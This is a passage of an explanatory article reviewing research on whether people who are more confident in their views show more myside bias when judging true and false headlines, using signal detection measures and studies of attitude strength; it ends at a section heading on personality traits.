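# Does Confidence in One's Beliefs Predict Bias in Judging Misinformation?

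## What do confidence and bias mean here, and how are they measured?

People more readily believe claims that suit their views than claims that go against them, whether the claims are true or false. Psychologists call this myside bias. It can appear on any subject a person already has an opinion about, though it is probably stronger on contentious subjects than on mundane ones. Misinformation researchers use it as one explanation of why people accept falsehoods, alongside the more obvious explanation that people cannot tell what is true.

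Some people show much more of this bias than others, and confidence may be part of the reason. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2024) summarised earlier experiments in which people who were surer of their beliefs showed a greater myside bias but were no better or worse at telling true claims from false ones. However, "confidence" and "bias" each have several meanings in this literature, and the conclusions depend a good deal on which ones a researcher has measured.

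### The judgement task

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. Volunteers read a series of short claims, usually in the form of news headlines, and mark each one true or false. Some of the claims are true and some are false, and half of each sort suit one political side while half suit the other. Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, used 60 headlines: 15 true and 15 false ones with a pro-Democrat slant, and the same numbers with a pro-Republican slant. They recruited Americans who identified with one party or the other and asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, each claim was true. (A separate group said whether they would share each story online. People share for many reasons besides truth, and in the first experiment those decisions bore no relation to whether the headline was true.)

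A pro-Democrat headline is congruent for a Democrat and incongruent for a Republican. Every headline therefore appears in both categories, which protects the comparison if one set of headlines happens to be more believable than the other.

If the set of headlines is unbalanced, partisan bias can look like accuracy. Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023), in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, began with 140 headlines, half of them true. Of the 70 false headlines, 54 favoured Republicans, and of the 70 true ones, 39 favoured Democrats. A Democrat who judged every headline that favoured Democrats true and every other headline false would get 93 right, while a Republican following the equivalent rule would get 47. The researchers therefore repeated their analyses on a balanced set of 64 headlines.

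"Congruent" is also a rough label, because most of these studies base it on a person's party, and many Republicans do not hold every view that a pro-Republican headline supports. Geers, Fischer and colleagues, in *The Political (A)Symmetry of Metacognitive Insight Into Detecting Misinformation*, coded their statements both by party and by whether people described themselves as liberal or conservative. The experiments in *Susceptibility to Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024) used people's attitudes towards the vaccines themselves, which are more directly related to the claims being judged.

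### Truth sensitivity, threshold and bias

Each answer has one of four outcomes. Judging a true claim true is a hit, and judging it false is a miss. Judging a false claim true is a false alarm, and judging it false is a correct rejection. People who worry about misinformation worry mainly about false alarms, but a person may have a high false alarm rate either because they can't tell true claims from false ones or because they believe nearly every claim.

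Counting correct answers does not distinguish bias from the ability to tell true statements from false ones. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) gives the extreme hypothetical case of one person who believes every statement and another who disbelieves every statement, both with the same score.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell two classes of things apart, assumes that each claim seems more or less plausible to the reader. True claims seem more plausible on average, but some false claims seem more plausible than some true ones. Plotted by plausibility, the two kinds of claim form overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the curve for true claims a little to the right. The reader sets a cut-off and accepts any claim that seems more plausible than that.

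Truth sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The acceptance threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the peaks:

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, 16% becomes about −1 and 99% becomes 2.33. A person with 99% hits and 1% false alarms has a d′ of 4.65, which is close to perfect. A person who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0. A positive c means a person is reluctant to call claims true, and a negative c means they do so readily. When c is 0, they reject true claims as often as they accept false ones.

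The value of z is infinite at 0% and 100%, and with 15 headlines in a group, people can easily accept all of them or none. Gawronski and colleagues therefore replaced a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of headlines in the group. With 15 headlines, those values are 3.3% and 96.7%, so the highest possible d′ in their task was about 3.7.

Myside bias needs one more step. The researcher works out c separately for the two kinds of claim and takes the difference:

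myside bias = c for incongruent claims − c for congruent claims

A positive value means that a person has a lower threshold for accepting claims that favor their own side. The value equals the average difference, in z units, between how readily the person accepts congruent and incongruent claims, with true and false claims weighted equally. It is called "partisan bias" in the experiments on political headlines and "belief bias" in those on vaccines. The term "bias" is disputed because congruent claims may simply seem more plausible to a person who holds all claims to the same standard.

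d′ and myside bias can move separately. Among the people who judged truth in the first experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, the correlation between the two was only 0.14 and fell just short of statistical significance, while the bias itself was large.

### Two people who discern equally well

Suppose a confident person and a doubtful person take the test and accept the following shares of the claims.

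| Person and type of claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, congruent | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Confident, incongruent | 50% | 16% | 0.99 | +0.50 |
| Doubtful, congruent | 77% | 40% | 0.99 | −0.24 |
| Doubtful, incongruent | 60% | 23% | 0.99 | +0.24 |

For the confident person's congruent claims, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.50) is 0. Their difference, d′, is 0.99, and minus half their sum, c, is −0.50. The same calculation gives the other rows. Truth sensitivity is the same throughout, so neither person is better at judging what is true. The confident person's bias is 0.99, about twice the doubtful person's 0.49 (calculated before rounding the two thresholds).

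The larger bias leads the confident person to make more errors on two kinds of claims. They believe 50% of the congruent falsehoods and reject 50% of the incongruent truths, compared with 40% of each for the doubtful person. The confident person also rejects more incongruent falsehoods and accepts more congruent truths, but this only partly offsets the extra errors. With 100 claims in each of the four groups, the confident person believes 66 falsehoods and rejects 66 truths, compared with 63 of each for the doubtful person.

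The gap is surprisingly small, at 132 errors in 400 answers against 126. Someone with the same d′ and no bias would still make 124. On a balanced test, myside bias mostly changes which errors a person makes and adds only a few to the total, so a study that measured only overall accuracy could easily miss it. Real news diets are rarely balanced. A person who sees mainly congruent claims still accepts half of the false ones, but has few chances to benefit from being suspicious of the other side's claims.

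Raw percentages can also mislead about discernment. Among congruent claims, the confident person accepts true ones at a rate 34 percentage points higher than false ones. For the doubtful person the gap is 37 points, which makes them look slightly more discerning. Under the bell-curve model, the two are equally discerning, and the three-point difference comes entirely from where each sets the cut-off for accepting a claim.

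The example's thresholds are equally far above and below zero, but real samples tend to be more sceptical. If both of the confident person's thresholds rise by 0.5, the bias stays at 0.99, but this person now believes 31% of congruent falsehoods and rejects 69% of incongruent truths. The bias now does most of its harm through disbelief. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* argues on roughly these grounds that gullibility is not the main source of inaccurate beliefs.

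### From perception to fake news

David Green and John Swets set out signal detection theory in 1966 in a book on perception, where the problem was how well an observer picks out a faint signal from noise. Psychologists later applied it to memory and eyewitness evidence, often with disappointing results. For example, witnesses who see the members of a police line-up one at a time pick out fewer innocent people, but this turned out to be because they are more cautious, not more accurate.

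In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues (2022) applied signal detection theory to an ongoing debate about why people believe partisan fake news. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had concluded in 2019 that people fall for it more through lazy thinking than through bias. They found that people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, were less likely to believe false headlines, whichever side the headlines suited. Pennycook and Rand reasoned that if people used their reasoning ability to defend their politics, those who did well on the test should have been more likely to believe falsehoods from their own side.

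Batailler and colleagues reanalysed the answers of roughly 3,400 participants in the two studies, calculating sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) separately for congruent and incongruent headlines. People who scored higher on the puzzles had higher sensitivity and, in the pooled data, a slightly higher threshold for all kinds of headlines. Myside bias was clear in both studies and did not differ in size between good and poor reasoners. The "lazy" and "biased" explanations are therefore compatible, since low reflection was associated with low sensitivity and political allegiance with a gap between thresholds. Pennycook and Rand had tested whether bias grows with reasoning skill, and finding that it does not grow doesn't show that it is absent.

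The reanalysis had weaknesses, some of which its authors acknowledged. Each participant had judged only a few headlines. The false headlines also came with dubious-looking sources and the true ones with mainstream sources, so some of the participants' apparent ability to discern truth may have come from recognising the sources. Gawronski and colleagues removed the sources, and in their second experiment they varied reflection directly by requiring some people to give a first reaction within seven seconds and giving others unlimited time and instructions to think. Thinking longer raised d′ a little when people judged truth, but it did not detectably change their bias.

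So a trait or a circumstance can be linked to sensitivity and have no visible link to bias. Confidence might instead be linked to bias and have no visible link to sensitivity, and the same measures can be used to test this. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research programme in which these measures have become standard. Gawronski also co-authored the 2022 reanalysis, which helps keep the methods consistent but means that agreement among these papers is not fully independent.

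### Four kinds of confidence

Bias at least has a formula. "Confidence" stands for at least four different things, and each has its own survey question.

| Kind of confidence | What the person is rating | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's views | Whether their own opinions are right | "How confident do you feel about your personal views?" (1 to 5) |
| Self-rated ability | Their skill at spotting false news | Compared with other Americans, how good are you at recognising made-up news? (1 to 100) |
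| Judgement confidence | One answer they have just given | How confident are you that you were right about this headline? (1 to 4) |
| Attitude strength | Their hold on one particular attitude | How important is vaccination to you personally, and how certain are you of your opinion on it? |

The main question concerns confidence in one's views. Gawronski and colleagues measured this in their third experiment, using the wording in the table. The measure is crude. It is a single question that does not mention politics, and the average answer was about 4 out of 5, so a "less confident" person in such a sample is often still fairly confident. Answers also had a correlation of 0.52 with how positively people felt about themselves, so the question may partly measure general good mood.

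Self-rated ability measures confidence in a skill rather than in one's opinions. Someone can be certain that immigration is too high, or too low, and still admit to being bad at spotting fabricated headlines. Researchers also usually ask people to rate themselves relative to others, so the answer depends partly on how capable they think other people are.

Judgement confidence is how sure a person is of a single answer. Dobbs and colleagues asked for it after each headline, on a scale from "not confident" to "very confident", which gave them 140 ratings per person, compared with one or two from the other methods. Researchers can use these ratings to test whether a person is more confident when right than when wrong, which they summarise in a measure called meta-d′. A person with low average confidence can still score well if their confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

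Attitude strength is the broadest of the four. It includes how certain a person is of an attitude, how extreme the attitude is, how much it matters to them and how well it resists change. These often go together, but someone can be completely certain that a moderate compromise on taxation is correct. Certainty consists of clarity, the sense of knowing what one thinks, and correctness, the sense that what one thinks is valid. A voter may know exactly where she stands on abortion and still accept that she could be mistaken. Only correctness matches confidence in one's views as defined here, and asking people how "confident" they feel does not separate correctness from clarity.

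Because of these differences, two studies of "confidence" can reach opposite results and both be right. Dobbs and colleagues describe an example. When researchers asked people at the end of a task to rank their ability against the general population, they found that people had little insight into how well they could detect falsehoods. A study that asked about confidence after every item found that insight was good. A person may know which of their own answers are shaky without knowing how they compare with other people. Answers to one or two questions are also a noisy measure, and noise pulls correlations towards zero, so a weak link between self-rated ability and performance may partly reflect a short questionnaire.

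## Do people who are more confident in their views show more bias?

People who are more confident in their views seem to show somewhat more myside bias, at least when they judge whether claims are true. But the link is small, and the experiments that found it do not establish that confidence causes the bias. Bertram Gawronski's research group at the University of Texas at Austin conducted those experiments. In its 2023 experiments on political headlines, the group measured two kinds of confidence and got noticeably different results for each.

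### Self-rated ability

Gawronski and colleagues ran their first experiment in June 2021 with 189 Democrats and 184 Republicans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After finishing the headlines, participants rated how well they could recognise made-up news in general and how well they had just done. The researchers averaged each person's two ratings. The mean was about 62 out of 100, and 77% of people placed themselves above average.

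Among the 185 people who judged truth, those who rated their ability more highly showed more bias (a correlation of 0.248). They were also better at telling true headlines from false ones (a correlation of 0.265), so their confidence had some basis. But Lyons and colleagues, who devised the questions, reported in 2021 that people who rated themselves higher did worse, and Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, found that general confidence predicted less accurate judgements.

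Squaring the correlation of 0.248 shows that one measure can statistically account for about 6% of the variation between people in the other. With only 185 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.38 (a 95% confidence interval), so the share could be anywhere from 1% to 14%. If both measures follow bell curves, someone in the more self-assured half of the sample has about a 58% chance of also being in the more biased half, compared with 50% if the two measures were unrelated.

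Skill at discerning truth (truth sensitivity) does not explain the link between self-rated ability and bias. Truth sensitivity and bias were nearly unrelated in this sample, and the correlation between self-rated ability and bias would still be about 0.22 among people with equal truth sensitivity.

A more serious problem is that people rated themselves after seeing the headlines, and one of the two questions asked how well they had judged them. Someone who sorts headlines by party will find most decisions easy and may think they did well. In that case, the bias would have produced the high rating. Self-rated ability also concerns a skill rather than a person's opinions, which the third experiment asked about directly.

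### An attempt to change people's confidence

Gawronski and colleagues designed their third experiment, in June 2022, to choose between two explanations of myside bias. In the first, people protect beliefs that are central to their identity because threats to those beliefs feel bad. In the second, people who are confident in a belief tend to dismiss claims that conflict with it, even without a wish to feel good.

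The researchers tried to distinguish between these explanations with a writing exercise. They asked 751 Democrats and Republicans to rank 11 non-political values and characteristics, including a sense of humour, athletics, creativity and relationships with friends and family. Participants then had five minutes to write about the one they had ranked first. Half explained why it was meaningful to them, which psychologists call self-affirmation. The other half described a time when they had failed to live up to it, which is called self-threat.

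The two explanations make opposite predictions about the effect of self-affirmation. If bias comes from protecting one's identity, people who have just affirmed themselves should feel secure enough to accept some unwelcome news, and so show less bias than people who have just recalled a failure. If bias comes from confidence, self-affirmation should make people surer of their views and therefore more biased.

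To check that the writing exercise had worked, the researchers then asked participants to rate how they felt about themselves and how confident they were in their views, both on five-point scales. In two earlier studies, self-affirmation had hardly changed either rating compared with a neutral writing task, so the researchers replaced the neutral task with self-threat to make the contrast stronger.

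This time the exercise did change participants' confidence and how they felt about themselves. Confidence averaged 4.17 after self-affirmation and 3.88 after self-threat, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. Feelings about oneself averaged 3.75 and 3.34, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. But the two groups showed practically the same bias (p = 0.82), so neither prediction came true.

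The researchers had anticipated that the two processes might cancel each other out, so before collecting the data they registered a plan for a further analysis, a regression that predicts a person's bias from which exercise they did, how they felt about themselves and how confident they were in their views. Among the 381 people who judged truth, the coefficient for confidence was 0.168 (p = 0.005). Of two people who did the same exercise and felt equally good about themselves, one who was a standard deviation more confident would on average have 0.168 standard deviations more bias. People who felt better about themselves showed slightly less bias, but this result was not quite statistically significant (coefficient −0.111, p = 0.062).

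| Kind of confidence | Task | Link with myside bias | Link with truth sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated ability | Judging truth (185 people) | 0.248 | 0.265 |
| Self-rated ability | Deciding whether to share (188 people) | 0.104, not significant | 0.054, not significant |
| Confidence in one's views | Judging truth (381 people) | 0.168 | Below 0.06, not significant |
| Confidence in one's views | Deciding whether to share (370 people) | 0.084, not significant | Below 0.06, not significant |

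The top two rows of the table are simple correlations and the bottom two are regression coefficients, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. Self-rated ability was associated with better discernment, but confidence in one's views was not. Gawronski and colleagues treat the two results on bias as support for the idea that bias rises with confidence, but the results on discernment are a reason to consider self-rated ability and confidence in one's views separately.

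The data also do not rule out a link between confidence in one's views and truth sensitivity, so confident people may not be exactly as discerning as everyone else. The coefficient is just under 0.06, but with a sample of this size, the true value could plausibly be as high as about 0.18, which is as large as the link with bias.

### How large is the link?

Confidence in one's views explains very little of the variation in bias. Squaring the correlation of 0.168 gives 2.8%, but some of that is shared with feeling good about oneself, which confident people also tend to do. Confidence alone explains about 2%.

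Without adjusting for how people felt about themselves, the correlation between confidence and bias would be even smaller, at about 0.11 based on the published figures. Confidence would then explain roughly 1% of the variation in bias. The adjustment strengthens the link because people who like themselves tend to be more confident but, if anything, slightly less biased. Both figures are valid, but the lower one is the right one for guessing which of two strangers is more biased from their confidence alone.

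The average person's bias, by contrast, was large, at about one standard deviation above zero for truth judgements in the third experiment. The regression gives an estimated bias of about 1.16 standard deviations for people one standard deviation above average in confidence, and about 0.83 for people one standard deviation below. The more confident group is therefore about 1.4 times as biased. This is a smaller difference than in the previous section's hypothetical example, where one person had twice the other's bias.

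Even very unsure people would probably be biased. If the same linear trend holds down to the bottom of the scale, people who are "not at all confident" in their views would still show more than a third of the average bias. Few people in the sample were close to that unsure, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that confidence changes the size of a bias that nearly everyone has.

The link between confidence and bias matters because bias affects which false claims people believe. To avoid circularity, Gawronski and colleagues calculated each person's bias and truth sensitivity from half of the headlines, then used them to predict which false headlines that person would believe in the other half. In all four of their experiments, more biased people believed more falsehoods that suited their own side and fewer that suited the other side. Truth sensitivity was a much weaker and less reliable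 predictor. Confident people should therefore believe more of their own side's falsehoods, but probably only slightly more, because confidence only weakly predicts bias.

It is also unclear whether confident people are more credulous about their own side's claims or more dismissive of the other side's. Gawronski and colleagues write that the tendency to dismiss incongruent headlines increased with confidence, but their regression predicts only the difference between a person's thresholds for accepting each side's claims. That difference can be the same for someone who trusts both sides' claims and someone who is wary of both. In their 2026 review, Gawronski and colleagues list a person's overall threshold as a separate cause of believing falsehoods, alongside truth sensitivity and myside bias. Testing confidence against each threshold separately would show which pattern is typical of confident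 people.

### Does confidence cause the bias?

The abstract of the 2023 paper states that truth sensitivity increased "as a function of" cognitive reflection and that partisan bias increased "as a function of" subjective confidence. Despite the parallel wording, the two claims are based on different kinds of evidence. The researchers randomly assigned people to think quickly or slowly, so they could conclude that thinking longer improved discernment. The corresponding random assignment for confidence had no detectable effect on bias, so the claim about confidence depends on a correlation.

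Gawronski and colleagues did report one result that seems to bridge this gap, an "indirect path" from the writing exercise to bias through confidence. Self-affirmation raised confidence by 0.35 standard deviations compared with self-threat, and each standard deviation of confidence went with 0.168 standard deviations more bias. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.06 standard deviations, which was statistically significant (p = 0.020). The equivalent path through people's feelings about themselves was about −0.05 (0.44 × −0.111) and was not significant (p = 0.086). The two paths almost cancel out, which would explain why the exercise had no overall effect on bias.

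Random assignment supports only the first step of this explanation, that the writing task changed confidence. Participants were randomly assigned to write about a cherished value or a failure, so the difference in average confidence between the groups must be due to the writing. But confidence was not randomly assigned within each group. Suppose that people who follow politics closely are both more confident and more biased, and that changing a person's confidence does not change their bias. The regression would still show that confident people are more biased. Multiplying this association by the effect of the writing on confidence would give a significant indirect path, even though confidence had caused none of the bias.

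The direct comparison between the two writing groups does not have this weakness. It showed no effect, but that is poor evidence that confidence has no effect. If the true effect through confidence is only 0.06 standard deviations, a study would need about 9,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it, even if nothing offset it. The experiment had 381 people judging truth, enough to rule out an overall change in bias of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation, but not a small one.

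Another problem is that the writing exercise changed how people felt about themselves more than it changed their confidence. After the researchers adjusted for those feelings, its effect on confidence was only just significant (p = 0.044). An exercise that made people doubt their political opinions without changing their self-esteem would be a much better test.

Gawronski and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation has other possible explanations. Bias might increase confidence, since people who reject most of the evidence against their views will find few reasons to doubt them. Participants reported their confidence after the writing exercise, apparently before they had seen any headlines, so they can't have felt confident because the headline task had gone well. But years of biased reading before the study could still have made them more confident.

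Political interest or ideology might also cause both confidence and bias. The researchers asked participants how interested they were in politics and how liberal or conservative they were, but did not include either answer in the regression. A lifelong activist is probably surer of her opinions than someone who votes out of habit, and she probably also agrees with more of the claims that favour her party. The experiment classed headlines as congruent or incongruent by party alone, so the habitual voter could appear less biased just because the party label describes his views less well. The data are public, so other researchers could check how much of the link remains after adjusting for interest and ideology.

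Repetition is another possible explanation for the correlation between confidence and bias. Gawronski and colleagues suggest that people in an echo chamber repeatedly hear claims that fit their ideology, that familiar claims are easier to process, and that this ease makes people more confident in their ideology and therefore more biased. But repetition could also make the claims themselves seem truer, and people might become more confident as a by-product. Both explanations predict the same correlation, but confidence helps cause the bias only in the first.

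The correlation could also be a fluke. The researchers registered no prediction about self-rated ability in the first experiment, and they described the regression in the third as exploratory. But they specified that regression in advance, so they could not have tried many versions and reported the most striking one. They tested two predictors for two tasks, which gives four chances of a false positive. The usual correction for four tests requires a p-value below 0.0125. The link between confidence and bias (p = 0.005) meets this threshold, but the indirect path (p = 0.020) does not. The correlation is therefore fairly likely to be real, but the evidence for a causal chain is considerably weaker.

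### Believing and sharing

Neither kind of confidence significantly predicted bias in decisions about what to share online. Gawronski and colleagues conclude that confidence may matter for what people believe and that other processes may drive what they share.

This is plausible, since sharing decisions bore almost no relation to truth in the later experiments either. In the fourth experiment, 569 people decided which headlines to share, and about half of them judged whether each headline was true just before deciding whether to share it. This group's sharing was less biased and slightly more sensitive to truth than the other group's. Yet even this group showed less bias when deciding whether to share headlines than when judging their truth. If sharing depends only loosely on belief, anything that affects belief will have a weaker connection with sharing than with belief itself.

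But the experiments do not show that confidence matters less for sharing. Similar underlying effects can easily produce a significant result for one task and a non-significant result for another. For self-rated ability, the correlations with bias were 0.248 for truth and 0.104 for sharing, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the true correlations were equal. For confidence in one's views, the coefficients were 0.168 and 0.084, and the corresponding probability is about 33%. Even combined, the two comparisons are not significant. Both estimates for sharing were positive, but any link with sharing is probably small and might be zero.

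### The same link for vaccines

The group found the link again when it studied vaccines instead of party politics. *Susceptibility to Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines* describes three preregistered experiments by Lea Nahon, Nyx Ng and Bertram Gawronski, with 961 people from the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants more readily accepted claims that matched their attitudes to the vaccines, and those more confident in their beliefs showed more of this bias.

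Bias again predicted belief in false claims much better than poor discernment did, and thinking more carefully again improved discernment without reducing bias. One finding specific to this subject was that how well people could tell true claims about the vaccines from false ones depended on their attitude to the vaccines. A study that only counted the falsehoods people believed would therefore have confused differences in what the camps knew with differences in what they were inclined to accept.

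These experiments make the link more credible. They cover different claims and a second country, so the result is less likely to depend on a few American political headlines. The researchers also defined congruent claims by each person's attitude to the vaccines, so the result cannot be due to people whose views differ from their party's. But people with stronger attitudes might be both more confident and more biased, so the experiments don't establish that confidence causes bias. A replication by an unconnected group would also be stronger evidence than another from Texas.

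Gawronski's group has become less inclined to explain bias by confidence alone. After the 2023 paper, Gawronski told PsyPost that the team had found "very little evidence" for motivated reasoning or wishful thinking (*Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility study suggests*). By 2026, Tyler Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski had run experiments that randomly assigned people an identity. These produced a bias even though the groups did not differ in what they already knew. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* quotes Hubeny calling for new tools to address motivated reasoning. The newer experiments do not contradict the correlation with confidence, but they make it harder to argue that strong prior beliefs fully explain the bias.

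The link between confidence and bias does not seem to extend to every trait one might expect to go with confidence. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, measured narcissism, intellectual humility and other traits, and found that none reliably predicted myside bias on both politics and vaccines. Being sure of one's views may therefore matter more than having a confident personality.

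## Do strong attitudes, or a confident character, predict the same bias?

In the best-known experiments on attitude strength, people with stronger attitudes judged political arguments with more bias, but this effect was clear on only one of the two issues. Participants in those experiments did not have to decide whether a claim was true. The evidence that personality predicts bias is even weaker. Traits such as narcissism and intellectual humility do not reliably predict myside bias, although the studies that tested them on true and false claims were too small to rule out a link as weak as the one between bias and confidence in one's views.

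### What makes an attitude strong?

In *Attitudes*, a review of research on the subject, Tormala and Rucker (2025) define a strong attitude as one that lasts and that affects what a person thinks and does. They call these two properties durability and impact. Researchers also measure other qualities under the name of strength, which Tormala and Rucker treat as predictors of it.

| Component | Meaning |
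|---|---|
| Extremity | How far the attitude is from neutral |
| Importance | How much the person cares about it |
| Certainty | How sure the person is of it |
| Knowledge | How much the person knows about the subject, or feels they know |
| Accessibility | How quickly the attitude comes to mind |
| Moralisation | How far the person sees the subject as a matter of right and wrong |
| Ambivalence | How mixed the person's reactions are (this weakens an attitude) |

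The components of a strong attitude correlate only modestly with one another. People who feel well informed about a subject often know little more than those who don't. Extreme attitudes can also be fragile. In experiments, people agreed emphatically that brushing one's teeth every day is useful, but they were easy to persuade otherwise because they had no practice defending the idea. A link between bias and one component is therefore only weak evidence of a link between bias and the others.

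Some components of attitude strength seem to affect bias. Tormala and Rucker report that people who feel knowledgeable process information in a more biased way, and that ambivalent people are less prone to confirmation bias. People who feel unsure of an attitude also read relevant information more carefully. But extra thought did not detectably reduce bias in the headline experiments by Gawronski and colleagues, so careful reading may not explain why less confident people show less bias.

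Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker showed in *Unpacking attitude certainty* (2007) that the two parts of certainty, clarity and correctness, have different causes. Learning that most other people shared their attitude made participants surer that it was correct, but no clearer about what it was. Stating the attitude repeatedly made it clearer to them without making it seem more correct. Both kinds of certainty made people harder to persuade.

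Confidence that one's opinion is correct is the more obvious source of myside bias. If I am sure that a policy works, a headline reporting its failure will seem likely to be false. Just knowing what my opinion is gives me no such reason to doubt the headline. But Gawronski and colleagues asked a question that did not separate this confidence from knowing one's opinion, so their results can't show which is associated with bias.

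*A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposed that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have, rather than always strengthening the attitude. On this view, someone certain that one side is right will dismiss the other side's claims more readily, while someone equally certain that both sides have a point might become more even-handed. Confidence would then predict bias best among people with one-sided views, and the link would be weaker in a sample that also included people who see merit in both sides.

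### Strong attitudes and opposing arguments

The classic test of attitude strength is Taber and Lodge's (2006) *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, which reports two experiments with 126 and 136 students. Each student answered six questions about their position on gun control or affirmative action (policies that favour disadvantaged groups in areas such as hiring) and four about how strongly they held it. They then rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, from 0 to 100.

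The arguments came from parties and campaign groups such as the National Rifle Association, and the researchers edited them to similar length and complexity. They repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. To measure this bias, Taber and Lodge subtracted each student's ratings of the arguments against a policy from their ratings of the arguments for it, then tested how much the resulting score changed with the student's own position. Both scales ran from 0 to 1, so a slope of 0.65 means that moving from complete opposition to complete support would shift the score by 65% of its scale. A slope of 0 means that a student's position made no difference.

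| Issue | Experiment | All students | Third with weakest attitudes | Third with strongest attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action | 1 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Affirmative action | 2 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Gun control | 1 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Gun control | 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Students with the strongest attitudes on affirmative action showed a lot of bias, while those with the weakest showed almost none. Attitude strength made no detectable difference on gun control in either experiment, but each third of the students contained only 17 to 24 people, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. A later experiment covering eight issues also found more bias among people with strong attitudes, so the affirmative action result is less likely to have been a fluke.

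Students with strong attitudes, and those who knew most about politics, spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with than on arguments they agreed with. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked students to list their thoughts, and almost all the thoughts about opposing arguments were criticisms. After reading four arguments on each side of affirmative action, students with strong attitudes held positions about 30% further from neutral than before, while those with weak attitudes had hardly changed their positions.

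Attitude strength was a less consistent predictor of what students chose to read. In another task, they could open 8 of 16 arguments, each labelled with the group that had made it. Strong attitudes went with more one-sided choices in only some of the comparisons. The third of students who knew most about politics chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time.

Taber and Lodge measured the strength of students' attitudes separately from their positions, which is the most useful feature of these experiments for the question of confidence. Some students held moderate positions strongly or extreme positions weakly. The correlation between strength and extremity was never above 0.20, so the third of students with the strongest attitudes was not just the third with the most extreme positions. Strength seems to matter apart from extremity, at least on affirmative action.

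But the study combined the four questions about strength into a single score, so certainty may not have been the part that mattered. The task was also quite different from judging headlines, because an argument is not usually true or false as a whole. A student might call an opponent's argument weak and still accept every fact in it. The task therefore has no hits or false alarms from which to estimate an acceptance threshold.

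### Do extreme partisans believe more falsehoods?

A test of this needs true claims as well as false claims that favour people's side. Counting only how many false claims people believe would not show whether they have a low threshold for believing claims or are poor at telling true claims from false ones.

Suppose a moderate accepts 40% of congruent false claims and 77% of congruent true ones, while a committed partisan accepts 50% of the false ones. If the partisan also accepts 84% of the true ones, the two discern equally well (d′ = 0.99), but the partisan has a lower threshold for accepting claims. If the partisan accepts only 69% of the true ones, the two have nearly the same threshold, but the partisan's d′ is about half the moderate's. A study that used only false claims could not distinguish these two cases. To measure myside bias, a study also needs incongruent claims, both true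 and false.

Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2022) met only part of this requirement in *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*. They asked 2,622 Americans to rate ten true and ten false headlines, and reported that myside bias and political conservatism predicted susceptibility better than numeracy or performance on reflection puzzles did. For several reasons, this isn't evidence that partisans have lower thresholds for their own side's claims.

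The team that built the test had removed headlines whose political slant distorted the results, so Roozenbeek and colleagues could not compare claims that fit people's politics with claims that didn't. Their scale of political ideology ran from very liberal to very conservative, so the correlation compares the right with the left and can't show whether people at either end differ from moderates. They used "myside bias" to mean a low score on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking, which measures whether respondents believe people ought to consider evidence against their opinions. Respondents who believe this may not do it themselves.

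Hubeny and colleagues used a similar questionnaire alongside a direct measure of myside bias. People who scored higher on the questionnaire were better at telling true claims from false ones, but they were not reliably less biased. The correlations with accuracy were 0.28 for political headlines and 0.37 for claims about vaccines. The result Roozenbeek and colleagues reported therefore probably reflects discernment rather than bias.

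Gawronski and colleagues did not adjust for how extreme people's politics were, so their results do not show whether confidence predicts bias among people whose politics are equally extreme. The simple correlation between confidence and bias was about 0.11. Extremity could account for all of it only if the correlation between extremity and confidence, multiplied by the correlation between extremity and bias, equaled about 0.11.

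If extremity and confidence had a correlation of 0.20, the highest that Taber and Lodge found between extremity and strength, extremity would need a correlation of 0.55 with bias to fully explain the link between confidence and bias. That is much larger than any correlation between bias and a personal characteristic in these studies. If extremity and confidence had a correlation of 0.50, extremity would need a correlation of only 0.22 with bias. The confidence question did not mention politics, so its correlation with political extremity is probably closer to 0.20. Confidence therefore probably predicts some bias that extremity does not, but only a study that measures both can confirm this.

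Hubeny and colleagues also checked whether interest in politics, political orientation, social media use, age, gender or education predicted bias. None did in both of their studies. This makes it a little less likely that confident people are more biased just because they follow politics more closely.

### Fifteen personality traits

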